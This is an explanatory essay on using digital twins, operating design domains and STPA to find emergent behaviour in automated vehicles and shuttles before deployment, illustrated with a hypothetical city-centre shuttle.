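# Using digital twins to find emergent behaviour in autonomous systems early in development

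## Digital twins, emergent behaviour and the operating design domain

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real or planned thing or place, built from data about it and detailed enough to stand in for it in tests. Developers of self-driving cars, uncrewed ships and other autonomous machines combine such models into a digital twin test environment, which simulates the place, traffic, weather, sensors and the machine itself. They test the machine there before using it around the public. They hope to find, among other things, emergent behaviour, which arises from the relations between parts or systems and which none of them shows alone.

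In a small example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), an automated vehicle and a scripted car set off on conflicting paths. The scripted car drives as the tester programmed it to, and the automated vehicle avoids it by adjusting its course. When the tester replaces the scripted car with another automated vehicle, keeping the same starting positions and destinations, the two collide.

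An automated vehicle repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans a trajectory, follows the first stretch of it and plans again. Each plan depends on a forecast of what nearby traffic will do. A car on a fixed script is easy to forecast because it does not react to the automated vehicle. A second automated vehicle also replans, so each adjustment by one changes the situation the other has just planned for. Cavaleri and colleagues, whose search method EVITA looks for encounters of this kind, attribute the collision in their motivating example to this mutual adjustment, but they do not say how often such collisions happen. A scripted car could in principle cause the same crash if the tester programmed it to retrace the second vehicle's exact path. But the tester would have to know that path beforehand, and the practical way to learn it is to let two automated vehicles meet.

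### The system of interest and its operating design domain

*Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020) describes emergent behaviour as coming from the relationships of a system's parts to one another and to other systems. Such behaviour usually appears only once the system is running, and it needs no component to fail, so older safety work tends to miss it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with the risk from faults and malfunctions. An engineer could follow it faithfully for both vehicles in the example and find nothing wrong with either.

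Moylan also writes that emergent behaviour does not depend on the individual parts, which is too strong if taken literally. If one of the two vehicles had a more cautious planner, the collision might well disappear. The parts influence the behaviour, even though none of them displays it alone. Emergent behaviour can also be desirable. Engineers design aircraft for controlled flight, which no single component can achieve alone.

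Looking for emergent behaviour requires defining where the system ends. The system of interest is the autonomous system under development, up to the boundary its designers control. Anything outside that boundary that affects the system or is affected by it is an interacting system, such as a cyclist, a traffic light or a tug crossing a harbour mouth. Another vehicle of the same make is also an interacting system, because the first vehicle does not command it. Moylan cites a 2006 proposal by Mogul, of HP Laboratories, to widen the system of interest to include these outside effects instead. Both definitions lead to much the same tests, but the narrower one separates what the designers can change from what they can only anticipate.

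The operating design domain (ODD), which most standards call the "operational design domain", is the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For a slow shuttle in a city centre, it would list the types of street, the range of speeds, the weather and the other road users. The ODD restricts what the vehicle will meet in service and defines what testers should simulate. Moylan treats a narrow ODD as a way to limit emergent behaviour, because the system then has fewer outside systems to interact with. A car at level 5, the highest level of driving automation defined by the standards body SAE, has no such restriction, and Moylan remarks that one could reasonably expect it to drive from London to Singapore.

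However, an ODD lists operating conditions but does not describe how vehicles might interact under them. An ODD that allows other automated vehicles covers the collision described above, but nobody reading it would have reason to suspect that collision.

Moylan is also concerned that automated vehicles with the same software will tend to respond to an awkward situation in the same way, so a dangerous response in one will occur in all of them. Human drivers respond differently from one another, and this variety dampens the effect.

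### Behaviour that the designers did not predict

Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, classify a system's behaviour by whether its designers predicted it and whether they want it. Predicted desirable behaviour is what the requirements specify. Predicted undesirable behaviour is a known problem, and they call ignoring it "engineering malpractice". Unpredicted desirable behaviour does no harm beyond hurting the designers' pride. Unpredicted undesirable behaviour could be catastrophic, and the purpose they give the digital twin is to reduce it.

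The collision between the two automated vehicles starts in this last category. Once a tester has seen it, it becomes a predicted undesirable behaviour that somebody has a duty to deal with. Much of the value of early testing comes from reclassifying behaviours in this way.

Grieves and Vickers argue that because no physical system exists during design, designers can work on a virtual one and run it under many conditions. By varying the simulation parameters across their whole possible range, designers can find the combinations and sudden jumps in behaviour that lead to disaster. A real rocket that explodes on the pad destroys both the rocket and the pad, while a team can recreate virtual ones at almost no cost. This low cost also lets a team test with a wide range of human operators, including the least qualified, whereas an expensive prototype would have gone to the most experienced. Grieves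 and Vickers attach some importance to this because they regard human interaction as the major source of unpredicted undesirable behaviour.

They concede that nobody can simulate everything, because a complex system may have thousands of parameters, and the combinations may exceed the computing power available. They expect this obstacle to shrink as computers improve. However, faster computers help with only part of the difficulty, because a parameter sweep covers only the parameters that somebody put into the model. If the model contains one automated vehicle and a fleet of scripted cars, varying speeds and starting positions won't make the scripted cars react.

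Grieves and Vickers also consider only what they call static emergent behaviour, which is present from the day the system is complete but nobody has noticed yet. They exclude systems that learn or modify themselves in use because, they argue, these become different systems over time. By the same reasoning, a vehicle that receives new driving software is a new system, and results from the old version do not automatically apply to it.

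The evidence in their chapter is thin. They argue from cost and the growth of computing, but the one recent engineering project they describe in any detail, a composite tank at NASA, counts against their argument. Two sets of predictions and the physical tests disagreed badly, and the more thorough analysis was not ready until production was well under way. They reasonably present the tank as a reason to want better twins, but it does not show that a twin would have done better.

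### Two meanings of weak and strong emergence

Engineers and philosophers both distinguish weak from strong emergence, but they define the terms differently. This matters here because a simulation can reveal strong emergence under only one of the two definitions.

Moylan takes his division of emergence into simple, weak and strong from Scott Page's lecture course *Understanding Complexity* (2009). Simple emergence occurs in systems that are not complex, as when wings, engine and controls together give controlled flight. According to Page, it is the only predictable kind. Designers expect weak emergence and want it or at least allow for it, but they cannot derive it from knowledge of the separate components. Moylan's example is a traffic jam that forms without a breakdown or an obstruction. Strong emergence is unexpected and goes unseen until it appears in a simulation or test or, worse, until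 the system in service meets a situation its designers did not anticipate. Moylan thinks it is most likely where strong interactions cross the system's boundary.

This usage is common among systems engineers. *Emergence* in SEBoK, the discipline's online handbook, gives the same three kinds, taken from Page. Holt (2024), a technical fellow at Boeing, calls the capabilities that engineers design into an aircraft weak emergence and reserves "strong" for the extreme case that analysis cannot predict.

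In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts and a rule, the microdynamic, that determines how the parts' states change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters or leaves the system, and any chance events. To simulate the system is to apply the rule repeatedly while feeding in those conditions.

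Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. The future of some patterns is obvious, but the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, expands irregularly and throws off debris. Bedau knows of no way to learn whether it will grow for ever except to run it and watch. He argues that this is not just a human limitation, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson (2013) that the notion still concerns our knowledge and not the world. The dispute matters little to someone testing a vehicle, because the run is necessary either way.

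*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) uses "weak" a little differently, for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles. Chalmers calls emergence "strong" when the high-level facts cannot be deduced from the low-level ones even in principle, and he finds only one clear case, consciousness. Bedau criticises a different idea of strong emergence, in which a whole has causal power over its parts that does not reduce to anything the parts do. He calls this "uncomfortably like magic".

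| | Moylan, after Page | Bedau | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Expected or allowed for, though the separate parts do not reveal it | Derivable from the parts' rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation | Unexpected, given the low-level principles |
| Strong | Unexpected until a simulation, a test or service brings it out | The whole has a causal power over its parts that does not reduce to theirs | Not deducible from the low-level facts, even in principle |

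The collision of the two automated vehicles is therefore strong emergence by Moylan's definition if nobody foresaw it. The philosophers would call it weak emergence at most, because it follows from the two planners, the physics of the vehicles and the starting positions, and simulating these produces it.

Because a simulation is itself a derivation, a digital twin can show weak emergence in the philosophers' sense but not strong emergence. This limit matters little to testers, since strong emergence in that sense may not exist. An International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) presentation that describes it includes the question "does this even exist at all?"

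The more serious limit concerns the other half of Bedau's definition, because a twin can derive consequences only from the rule and external conditions it has been given. A model of a junction without cyclists will never show how the vehicle and a cyclist disrupt each other, even after a million simulated hours. Moylan lists this among the limitations of any such facility, noting that unidentified interactions make the twin less effective, while including systems that never interact with the vehicle makes it slower and less useful. Interactions can also be lost when modellers deliberately simplify a system. *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning* (Wagg, Burr and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to simplify a system, which are to split it into components and to approximate or neglect some of the physics. Both are respectable practice, but either can remove the interaction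 that would have produced the emergent behaviour.

### What counts as a twin

A fair objection to using digital twins early in development is that a twin needs a physical counterpart, and the machine does not exist yet.

Grieves and Vickers define a digital twin as a set of information that fully describes a "potential or actual" manufactured product. They distinguish a prototype, which holds the information needed to make the product (requirements, a three-dimensional model, and lists of materials and processes), from an instance, which describes one particular product and stays linked to it for life. Because a prototype comes before anything physical, a digital twin can exist before the product is built. However, their definition requires a description that runs from the atomic level to the overall geometry, and no test environment for a vehicle comes near that level of detail.

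Other definitions require the live link. In *Digital Twins for Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, Esterle, Ejersbo and colleagues distinguish models, digital shadows and digital twins by the direction of data flow. A plain model receives no data from the deployed system and gradually becomes inaccurate. A digital shadow receives data from the physical system as it runs. A digital twin also sends information back, for instance to trigger an emergency stop when the vehicle departs from the twin's predictions. Wagg and colleagues also define a twin by two-way coupling with a physical counterpart, but acknowledge that in engineering design the physical system may not exist yet.

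The UK government's guidance, *Digital Twin (official)* *(2025)*, is meant to accommodate both. A twin must belong to a single known physical entity and allow data to flow in both directions, but before manufacture a running twin may count as "disconnected" if it is ready for the link and meets the other requirements. One requirement is that the twin match its counterpart to a known tolerance and without statistical bias, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish this by measurement before the vehicle is built.

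In practice the difficulty is smaller, because early in development the digital twin is often of the place rather than the machine. OmniCAV, the project Moylan describes, built its twin from a 32-kilometre loop of road in Oxfordshire, which surveyors could scan whether or not the vehicle was finished. The team modelled the vehicle from its manufacturer's data and included as much of the real software and hardware as they could. A strict reader might call the result a detailed simulation of a real road rather than a digital twin. The same paper describes a twin of Plymouth Sound that was then under development at Thales UK. It would take live data from weather sensors, depth sensors and vessel tracking, which brings it closer to the stricter definitions.

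For finding emergent behaviour before deployment, a digital twin's resemblance to the real system matters more than a live data link. Two vehicles can react to each other in a road model with no data feed, but not in a connected model that leaves one of them out. The stricter definitions are still useful in practice because a physical counterpart provides measurements for checking the model. Without one, confidence in the twin has to rest on other evidence. *Digital Twin (official)* treats twins of components and factories as proven technology, but twins of environments, including transport, as currently unproven.

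### Moylan's thesis

Moylan claims that developers of a complex autonomous system can use a digital twin to find the emergent behaviours that affect its safety while development is still at an early stage. His condition is that they already understand their own system well, along with everything it will interact with inside its ODD. Digital twins are appealing partly because demonstrating safety on the road requires so much driving. Moylan cites a RAND calculation that automated vehicles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate that they match the fatality rate of human drivers, and he argues that well-chosen critical scenarios can greatly reduce that distance.

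The thesis depends heavily on this condition. A team that already understood every interaction would find few surprises, and a team that had missed one would leave it out of the twin. There must therefore be useful cases in which developers know which systems will meet but not what will happen when they do. The example of the two automated vehicles shows that such cases exist, but Moylan's paper does not establish how much of the danger arises in them, which is an empirical question. Moylan was responsible for the driving-simulation product line at XPI Simulation, one of the OmniCAV partners, and wrote while the project was still under way. He describes how the facility would work but reports no emergent behaviour that it had found. To support the thesis, a twin would have to reveal a dangerous interaction that its developers had not foreseen, before the vehicle went into service, and a real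 vehicle would then have to behave in the same way.

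## Mapping the system and everything it interacts with

Moylan's thesis applies only to developers who understand the system of interest and the systems around it. They can build that understanding in five steps: write the operational design domain (ODD), compare it with where the system will actually run, list the interacting systems, state what passes between each pair, and decide which ones to model. Later steps tend to expose gaps in earlier ones, so developers should expect to go through the steps more than once.

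The low-speed city-centre shuttle that Moylan mentions can illustrate all five. He gives only the headings of its ODD, so the route, figures and control room below are hypothetical.

### Writing the ODD

A shared vocabulary makes an ODD easier to check. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), usually known as PAS 1883, provided a minimum hierarchy of terms for road vehicles. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which adds a format that both people and machines can read. BSI withdrew the 2020 edition in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), which explains how to apply the international standard. BSI has also issued an ODD taxonomy for aviation, and maritime bodies are working out how the ODD fits with their own concept of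 an "operational envelope", according to WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, a progress report from the University of Warwick.

The 2020 hierarchy had three branches: scenery (roads, junctions and zones), environmental conditions (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). For each branch, the writer states what the ODD includes and within what limits. The shuttle's scenery might consist of streets with a 20 mph limit, signalled junctions with working lights, and one pedestrianised square. Its environmental conditions might allow rain up to a stated rate and require a mobile signal. Its dynamic elements would include pedestrians, cyclists, vans, buses and other shuttles. Limits can also depend on one another, so the shuttle might be limited to 15 mph on a dry day but 10 mph in the rain.

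HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), written with the University of York and two other partners for the UK Department for Transport, criticises these branches. Traffic cones fall under scenery, although they move about as traffic does. Connectivity falls under the environment, although engineers can design and control it, unlike the weather. The branch for dynamic elements also contains much less detail than the one for environmental conditions, which is a worse problem for anyone looking for emergent behaviour. A developer who used the 2020 edition as a checklist would get much more help with the weather than with the road users who react to the vehicle. The report predates the ISO standard, so these criticisms may not apply to it.

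The writer also has to decide how finely to divide each item. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026 version) uses the term "operational domain model" for the ODD. It argues that the ODD for a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area should list children and adults separately, because the differences between them affect safety. Likewise, an office robot's ODD should give the material of the doors, since some sensors, such as lidar, can miss a translucent one. But each subdivision multiplies the combinations to analyse, and too many make the analysis impossible.

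Hawkins and colleagues give no formula for the right level of detail, but HORIBA MIRA requires the description of the deployment site to be at least as detailed as the categories in the vehicle's software. If the shuttle's perception system distinguishes walkers from runners, the description must too. Testing may need finer categories, for instance to check that the shuttle detects someone whose coat hides the movement of their legs.

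### Comparing the ODD with the real street

An ODD records the conditions in which the designers intend the vehicle to operate. HORIBA MIRA pairs it with a target operating domain, which records the conditions the vehicle will meet where it is used. The target operating domain must identify an actual route or area, for example by coordinates, whereas an ODD may describe a type of place.

HORIBA MIRA uses roundabouts to illustrate the comparison. Suppose the ODD covers roundabouts with a radius between 4 and 25 metres, and the route has only roundabouts between 4 and 15 metres. The vehicle is then compatible with the route, and the larger roundabouts matter only for other deployments. If a survey finds a roundabout on the route with a radius of 3.8 metres, there is a discrepancy to resolve. The shuttle's developers might similarly find that a loading bay narrows one lane below the ODD's minimum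 width. They could redesign and retest the shuttle for the narrower lane, change the route, or ask the council to move the bay.

A survey can establish the permanent features in one visit, but road users and weather take longer. HORIBA MIRA warns that summer data would miss winter weather and clothing. A group representing vulnerable road users told its researchers that a typical cyclist rides at 10 or 15 mph but some reach 30 mph. A short survey could easily miss those faster riders. The ODD therefore has to be checked against the target operating domain, and the target operating domain against the real street, because an ODD that matches a careless survey is of little use.

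The comparison also prevents developers from dismissing a hazard because they left it out of the ODD. HORIBA MIRA would require both domains to include anything that the vehicle can foreseeably encounter and might have to brake or swerve for immediately. On a university campus, nobody can rule out e-scooters, so developers would have to include them even if they never intended the vehicle to share space with them. They could exclude heavy rain, because the vehicle can respond to it with a controlled stop.

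Some of those HORIBA MIRA consulted objected to tying the target operating domain to one location, because they wanted to approve a vehicle once and deploy it anywhere. HORIBA MIRA replied that tests in Greenwich and Coventry could not show that a vehicle was safe in Milton Keynes, since small differences in road markings or sightlines might change its behaviour. This was a judgement about the technology of 2022. Studying the actual site also matters for emergent behaviour, because street layout partly determines which road users meet and how much room they have to react.

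### Listing the systems and their exchanges

Developers readily think of what the shuttle needs for its job, such as passengers and traffic lights. Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to include "non-mission interactions", meaning encounters with people or things that have no part in the task. The shuttle might, for example, encounter a street performer's audience or another company's delivery robot.

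Developers also tend to overlook the organisations around a machine. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 demonstration projects from a York research programme on autonomous systems. Only one, on AI in ambulance dispatch, had applied a method for understanding the wider system of people and work that the technology would join. The method covered people, tasks, tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environments. The paper gives the example of an autonomous ship, which depends on port, docking, maintenance and navigation services, and warns that hazards can arise when interactions with these services go wrong. The review suggests that engineers rarely do this mapping unprompted, though it does not show that the other 21 projects missed any particular hazard.

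Hawkins and colleagues break each scenario into steps to find out what passes between the systems. If the shuttle is leaving a stop, the scenario starts when the doors close and ends when the shuttle has joined the traffic. Along the way, the shuttle has to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cyclist is approaching from behind, and choose between pulling out and waiting. The analyst then marks each step that involves something in the ODD, such as the cyclist, the driver behind or a late passenger running for the door.

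The table below gives one possible result for the shuttle.

| Interacting system | Relevant ODD attribute | From the shuttle | To the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (adults and children listed separately) | Dynamic elements; pedestrianised square | Its movement, sound and apparent intention to give way | Their position and movement, including stepping out in front |
| Cyclists and e-scooter riders | Dynamic elements; range of speeds | The gap it leaves, its braking | Their position, speed and overtaking |
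| Drivers of cars, vans and buses | Dynamic elements; speed limit, loading bays | Its indicators and braking, the queue behind it | Their following distance, overtaking and parking |
| Other shuttles in the fleet | Dynamic elements; number on the route | Its position and movement | Their position and movement |
| Traffic signals | Scenery; junctions with working signals | Its presence at a detector, if there is one | A red or green light, or none |
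| Remote operators | Connectivity; an operator available | Video, its status, requests for help | Permission to proceed, a new route, an order to stop |
| Mobile network | Connectivity; minimum signal | Data to carry | Messages on time, late or not at all |

Including the shuttle, there are eight systems, which form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). The table covers only the seven pairs that include the shuttle, but some of the other 21 also affect it. For example, when the shuttle stops for a pedestrian, an impatient van driver may pull out to overtake and force a cyclist to swerve into the shuttle's path. A map centred on the shuttle would omit the important interaction, between the driver and the cyclist. Some behaviour also requires three systems at once, and there are 56 possible groups of three. No team will analyse all of these combinations on paper, which is one reason to run the systems together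 in a twin.

### Tracing control and feedback with STPA

Once the exchanges are listed, engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find which ones could be dangerous. Moylan cites Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) for the method. STPA treats an accident as a control problem, in which a person or system gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because feedback was wrong, late or missing. This can happen even when every component works as specified. The OmniCAV project used STPA as one of its three sources of test scenarios.

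The analysis starts with the losses the team wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shuttle, one loss is an injury to a person in the street. A corresponding hazard is the shuttle moving while someone is too close in front of it. Another hazard is the shuttle stopping where it blocks an ambulance.

Next, the team draws the control structure. The shuttle's diagram could have four boxes in a column. The top box is the control-room manager, who decides how many shuttles each remote operator looks after. The boxes below are the remote operator, the shuttle's driving software, and the motor, brakes and steering. Downward arrows represent commands: the manager's staffing rules, the operator's permission to proceed, and the software's instructions to brake or turn. Upward arrows represent feedback: the operator's workload, the shuttle's video and requests for help, and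 its measured speed. Pedestrians, cyclists, drivers and signals appear beside the column, with arrows between them and the shuttle. The people in the diagram are controllers too, so the team examines their commands in the same way as the software's.

The team then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities. For the operator's permission to proceed past an obstruction, they are:

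- The operator does not give permission, and the shuttle goes on blocking a junction that an ambulance needs.
- The operator gives permission while a child is standing just out of the camera's view.
- The operator gives permission too late, after the gap in the traffic has closed.
- The permission stays in force too long, so the shuttle is still acting on it when a cyclist arrives.

Finally, the team looks for the causes of each unsafe command. A controller acts on a picture of the situation that can differ from reality. For example, the operator who approves the move may be looking at video that is two seconds old. The shuttle can then move towards the child even if the network meets its specification, the operator follows the procedure and the shuttle carries out the command correctly. The team can turn this into a requirement, such as that the shuttle must check its path again before acting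 on any permission.

Hawkins and colleagues use a related technique to analyse the machine's own decisions. At each decision point, they list the options and combine them with the real state of the world and the state the machine has inferred. A car that enters a roundabout because it has not detected a cyclist is an obvious danger. The technique also identifies a less obvious one, in which the car stops for a cyclist who is not there and the driver behind runs into it.

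Their guidance covers the safety of a single autonomous system, including its interactions with other systems, autonomous or not. It does not explicitly address the additional problems that arise when several autonomous systems collaborate, so the shuttle's developers would have to extend it. When two shuttles meet, each has a belief about the other's next move. A table that lists only one shuttle's beliefs leaves out the mutual adjustment that caused the collision Cavaleri and colleagues describe.

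STPA can include the shuttles and the operator they share, but it does not calculate what happens when all the control loops run at once. Suppose one operator looks after ten shuttles and needs 30 seconds for each request. If every shuttle requests help once an hour, the operator is busy for five minutes in the hour. If a power cut turns off the traffic signals and all ten request help at the same moment, the last one waits four and a half minutes before the operator looks at it, possibly while standing in a junction. The STPA diagram shows that the ten shuttles depend on one person, and a twin can add how long the queue gets, where the shuttles are standing and how other drivers respond.

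### Deciding which systems to model

Developers can make either of Moylan's two errors here, leaving out an interaction or including an irrelevant system. For example, if the operator's permission always arrives instantly in the twin, the ten shuttles will never queue. The results will look reassuring, and nothing in them will show that an interaction is missing.

If an irrelevant system is included, someone has to build, connect and check an extra model, and the computer has to run it in every test. The number of possible tests also grows very quickly. HORIBA MIRA calculates that a scenario with 20 parameters, each divided into ten steps, has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. Adding an irrelevant system with three such parameters would multiply the total by a thousand. Testers can run a sample of the combinations instead, but part of that sample would then cover differences that do not matter.

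Leaving out a relevant system is more dangerous than including too many, because users will notice a slow simulation but not a missing system. It therefore makes sense to include a system of uncertain relevance in a crude form and refine it only if it proves to matter.

Neither Moylan nor the guidance described above offers a rule for deciding. The following test is a proposal, reasoned from the shuttle example, and it has no experimental support yet. Developers should model a system if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

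1. Does it react to the system of interest in a way that comes back to affect it?
2. Do many units depend on it at once?
3. Would its failure take the system of interest outside its ODD?

Pedestrians, cyclists, drivers and the other shuttles qualify under the first question, and they need models that react. A recording of their past movements is not enough, for the same reason that a scripted car did not reveal the collision between two automated vehicles. Remote operators qualify under the first two questions, so the twin needs a limited number of them with realistic response times. The mobile network qualifies under the second question, though a simple model that delays or drops messages may suffice. Traffic signals on a fixed timer do not react to the shuttle, but they qualify under the third question because the ODD requires working signals.

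The test can also add systems to the original list. The shuttle runs on its battery and exchanges nothing with the electricity grid while driving, but the signals and phone masts both depend on the grid. One power cut could therefore affect every shuttle in two ways at once, much as a blackout in San Francisco disrupted a fleet of robotaxis in December 2025. To simulate this, the twin needs only a switch that turns off the signals and masts in one district, not a model of the power stations.

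A railway station near the route would fail the test. Its trains release crowds of pedestrians, but the trains do not respond to the shuttle. The developers can leave the trains out and reproduce their effect by adding a burst of pedestrians every quarter of an hour.

The first question has a weakness, since developers may not know whether a reaction comes back to the shuttle until they have run the twin. They can make a rough model of the doubtful system and run the same scenarios with and without it. If the shuttle behaves differently, they should keep the system in the twin. This takes some computing time and can still miss an effect that appears only in scenarios nobody chose. Hawkins and colleagues recommend having a range of experienced people review the scenarios and checking them against data from systems in operation. Developers should also record what they excluded and why, so that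 those reviewers can challenge the exclusions.

### Narrowing the ODD

The developers could also shrink the map by restricting the ODD, as Moylan suggests. If the shuttle runs only on one street closed to cars, they can remove drivers from the list of eight, which reduces the number of pairs from 28 to 21.

This works only if the restriction changes what the shuttle encounters. Closing the street to cars, running only at certain hours or keeping the shuttle inside a mapped area would do that, but deleting e-scooters from the ODD while people still ride them there would not. HORIBA MIRA also doubts that developers can avoid testing at a particular site by writing a very tight general ODD. If only one place matches the ODD, they cannot deploy elsewhere. If several places match, differences that the ODD does not mention may still change the vehicle's behaviour.

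Every restriction also makes the shuttle less useful. If it stops in the rain, passengers can't use it when they most want to, and if it avoids the busy square, it may not take them where they want to go. As a compromise, HORIBA MIRA suggests giving a vehicle more than one ODD, so that it can slow down in heavy rain instead of stopping.

A narrow ODD also has more edges for the shuttle to cross, and each crossing is itself an interaction. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. In a channel of varying width, it may repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back, sometimes when the crew is not ready. They report that a driver who takes over an autonomous car can need around 35 seconds to stabilise its steering. Because of its sensors, a vehicle close to a limit may also switch rapidly between judging itself inside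 and outside the ODD, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it treat itself as outside for a minimum time.

The limits of a fleet's operational design domain (ODD) can create new emergent behaviour. HORIBA MIRA's rule allows developers to exclude heavy rain because one vehicle can make a controlled stop. But a cloudburst reaches every shuttle in the city centre within minutes. If they all stop, they may block the streets and call the same few operators at once. A lower rainfall limit keeps each shuttle from driving in conditions it cannot handle, but makes these simultaneous stops more frequent. Developers who narrow the ODD should therefore keep its limits in the twin and test what happens when the whole fleet reaches one at the same time.

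## Building the twin before the machine exists

At this point the shuttle's developers have listed the systems to model but haven't built the shuttle. They can model the streets, traffic and signals first and represent the shuttle with a few simple rules. They then replace those rules with real software, and then real hardware, as each becomes available.

Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Co-evolving development, implementation and Operational SMS using a Digital Twin*, propose something similar for safety-critical projects in general. "SMS" stands for safety management system, the arrangements an operator uses to control hazards in service. Engineers would model the whole system before implementing it, then compare the real system with this baseline as it develops and assess the effect of each change. Faulkner and Nicholson also ask whether a twin could check the credibility of documents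 submitted for "approval in principle", so that problems are found early and do not delay the introduction to service.

The shuttle's developers could apply this idea to the control room. If they include the rule of one operator to ten shuttles in the first version of the twin, they can find out whether the rule works before recruiting any operators.

### The layers around the system

A twin of a street needs two descriptions. A traffic simulator works with lanes, speed limits and permitted turns, while simulated cameras and lidar need the shapes and surfaces of kerbs, walls and parked vans. The two have to line up. If they are half a metre apart, a simulated van that keeps to its lane may appear in the shuttle's sensor data to be driving along the pavement, and the shuttle will brake because of an error in the twin.

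Weather and light come next. The simulation in the European research project AITHENA had five positions of the sun in each of three seasons (spring and autumn counted as one) and two to four kinds of weather per season, which allowed 50 combinations (Gkentsidis, Munté and colleagues, 2025, *D4.2 Report on physical set-up, digital twin and hybrid testing approaches*). One partner used the resulting camera and radar data to test object detection. A team looking for emergent behaviour would want rain to lengthen braking distances and make pedestrians hurry across the square, as well as blur the camera image.

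The signals layer includes traffic lights, satellite positioning and the mobile network. Several vehicles share each of these, and the model has to reflect that. For example, one failed mobile mast could disconnect ten shuttles at once. If each shuttle loses its connection 1% of the time and the twin draws these losses independently, the probability of all ten being disconnected together is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, so the simulation will practically never show it.

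Sensors and actuators need models too, because a virtual vehicle cannot use real cameras or brakes. Vehicles can affect one another's sensors, although developers usually think of a sensor model as covering only one vehicle and its surroundings. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Collaborative R&D Competition Results* lists a project called COSMOS, in which the carmaker JLR and two partners set out to simulate and reduce sensor interference in traffic. A twin that calculates each vehicle's lidar separately cannot show this interference, however accurate each calculation is.

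### What a few rules can show

The first version of the shuttle is a behavioural model, a set of rules for when it speeds up, slows down, gives way and asks for help. It contains no driving software. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) notes that full-scale twins often need significant infrastructure, while lighter ones need fewer resources. At this stage, a light twin is enough to find several kinds of emergent behaviour.

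Traffic waves are a good example. In a simple textbook model, each vehicle adjusts its speed to match that of the one in front. Its acceleration is the difference between the two speeds multiplied by a sensitivity, λ, and it responds after a delay of τ seconds. If λ × τ is less than one half, a small disturbance shrinks as it passes down a line of vehicles. If the product is larger, slow disturbances grow, and light braking at the front of a long line can bring vehicles at the back to a halt.

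Suppose the planned shuttle has a sensitivity of 0.8 per second and a delay of 0.5 seconds. The product is 0.4, so a line of shuttles absorbs a disturbance. An engineer then smooths the sensor readings, which raises the delay to 0.7 seconds. The product becomes 0.56, and the line produces waves. Each shuttle still follows the one in front without hitting it, so a test with two vehicles would probably not raise concern.

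Behavioural models can also show deadlock, in which vehicles block one another and none can move. Two shuttles that meet beside a loading bay will deadlock if each has a rule to wait until the other has passed. Gkentsidis and colleagues describe a related case in the traffic simulator VISSIM, in which a stopped vehicle blocks its lanes. Human drivers and automated cars with a "trusted" status can overtake on the opposite side of the road, but the other automated cars have to wait. After a set delay, a script finds the stuck cars and permits them to overtake. The team repeats each mix of traffic ten times with different random numbers and measures delays across the network.

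This is an easy way to learn how much disruption the waiting cars could cause. It cannot predict how a real blockage would end, because the script determines how the simulated one ends. The real cars might wait indefinitely or all call a remote operator.

Simple vehicle models also make it practical to study whole fleets. In *Simulation of self-driving fleets brings their deployment in cities closer*, Dunning reports that researchers at Imperial College London analysed tens of thousands of possible deployments, varying the service and how the operator managed the fleet, to estimate effects such as congestion. A team could not run that many cases if it had to simulate detailed sensors on every vehicle.

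### Adding real software and hardware

In *Interoperable Simulation*, Soltani describes how a UK project developed an emergency brake warning in stages. When a car brakes hard, it broadcasts a message, and the car behind displays a warning to its driver. The engineers first tested the algorithms for both cars with a standard vehicle model. They then converted the algorithm into C++ code and connected it to the driver's display and to vehicle-to-vehicle communication equipment. After that they added a driving simulator with a person at the wheel, and finally a real vehicle on a test track.

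Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real code against a simulated world. It can reveal behaviour that comes from details nobody thought to include in the rules. For example, the shuttle's software might retry a failed connection every five seconds. When a phone mast comes back after a power cut, ten shuttles try to reconnect at the same moment, overload the server, fail and try again together five seconds later. A behavioural model would miss this unless its author already knew about the retry timer.

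Running the real software does not guarantee realistic timing, however, because many simulators pause the virtual world while the software calculates. Suppose the shuttle normally needs 0.1 seconds to plan its next move but 0.4 seconds in a crowded square. At 15 mph, it travels two metres further in the extra 0.3 seconds. A simulator that waits for the answer leaves out those two metres, along with any trouble that arises when two shuttles both act on old plans.

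To include these delays, engineers use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the shuttle's own computer to a world simulated in real time. They can also add the real brake controller and the wiring between it and the computer. Messages may then arrive late because the computer is busy or the vehicle's internal network is full.

As a final stage before public roads, a team can test a complete vehicle on a closed track with virtual traffic around it. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) describes a platform that does this with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and SUMO, a traffic simulator. The real vehicle transmits its motion by radio, and a "shadow" vehicle in the simulation copies it. Other simulated vehicles can react to the shadow, so a team with only one working shuttle can test it in traffic.

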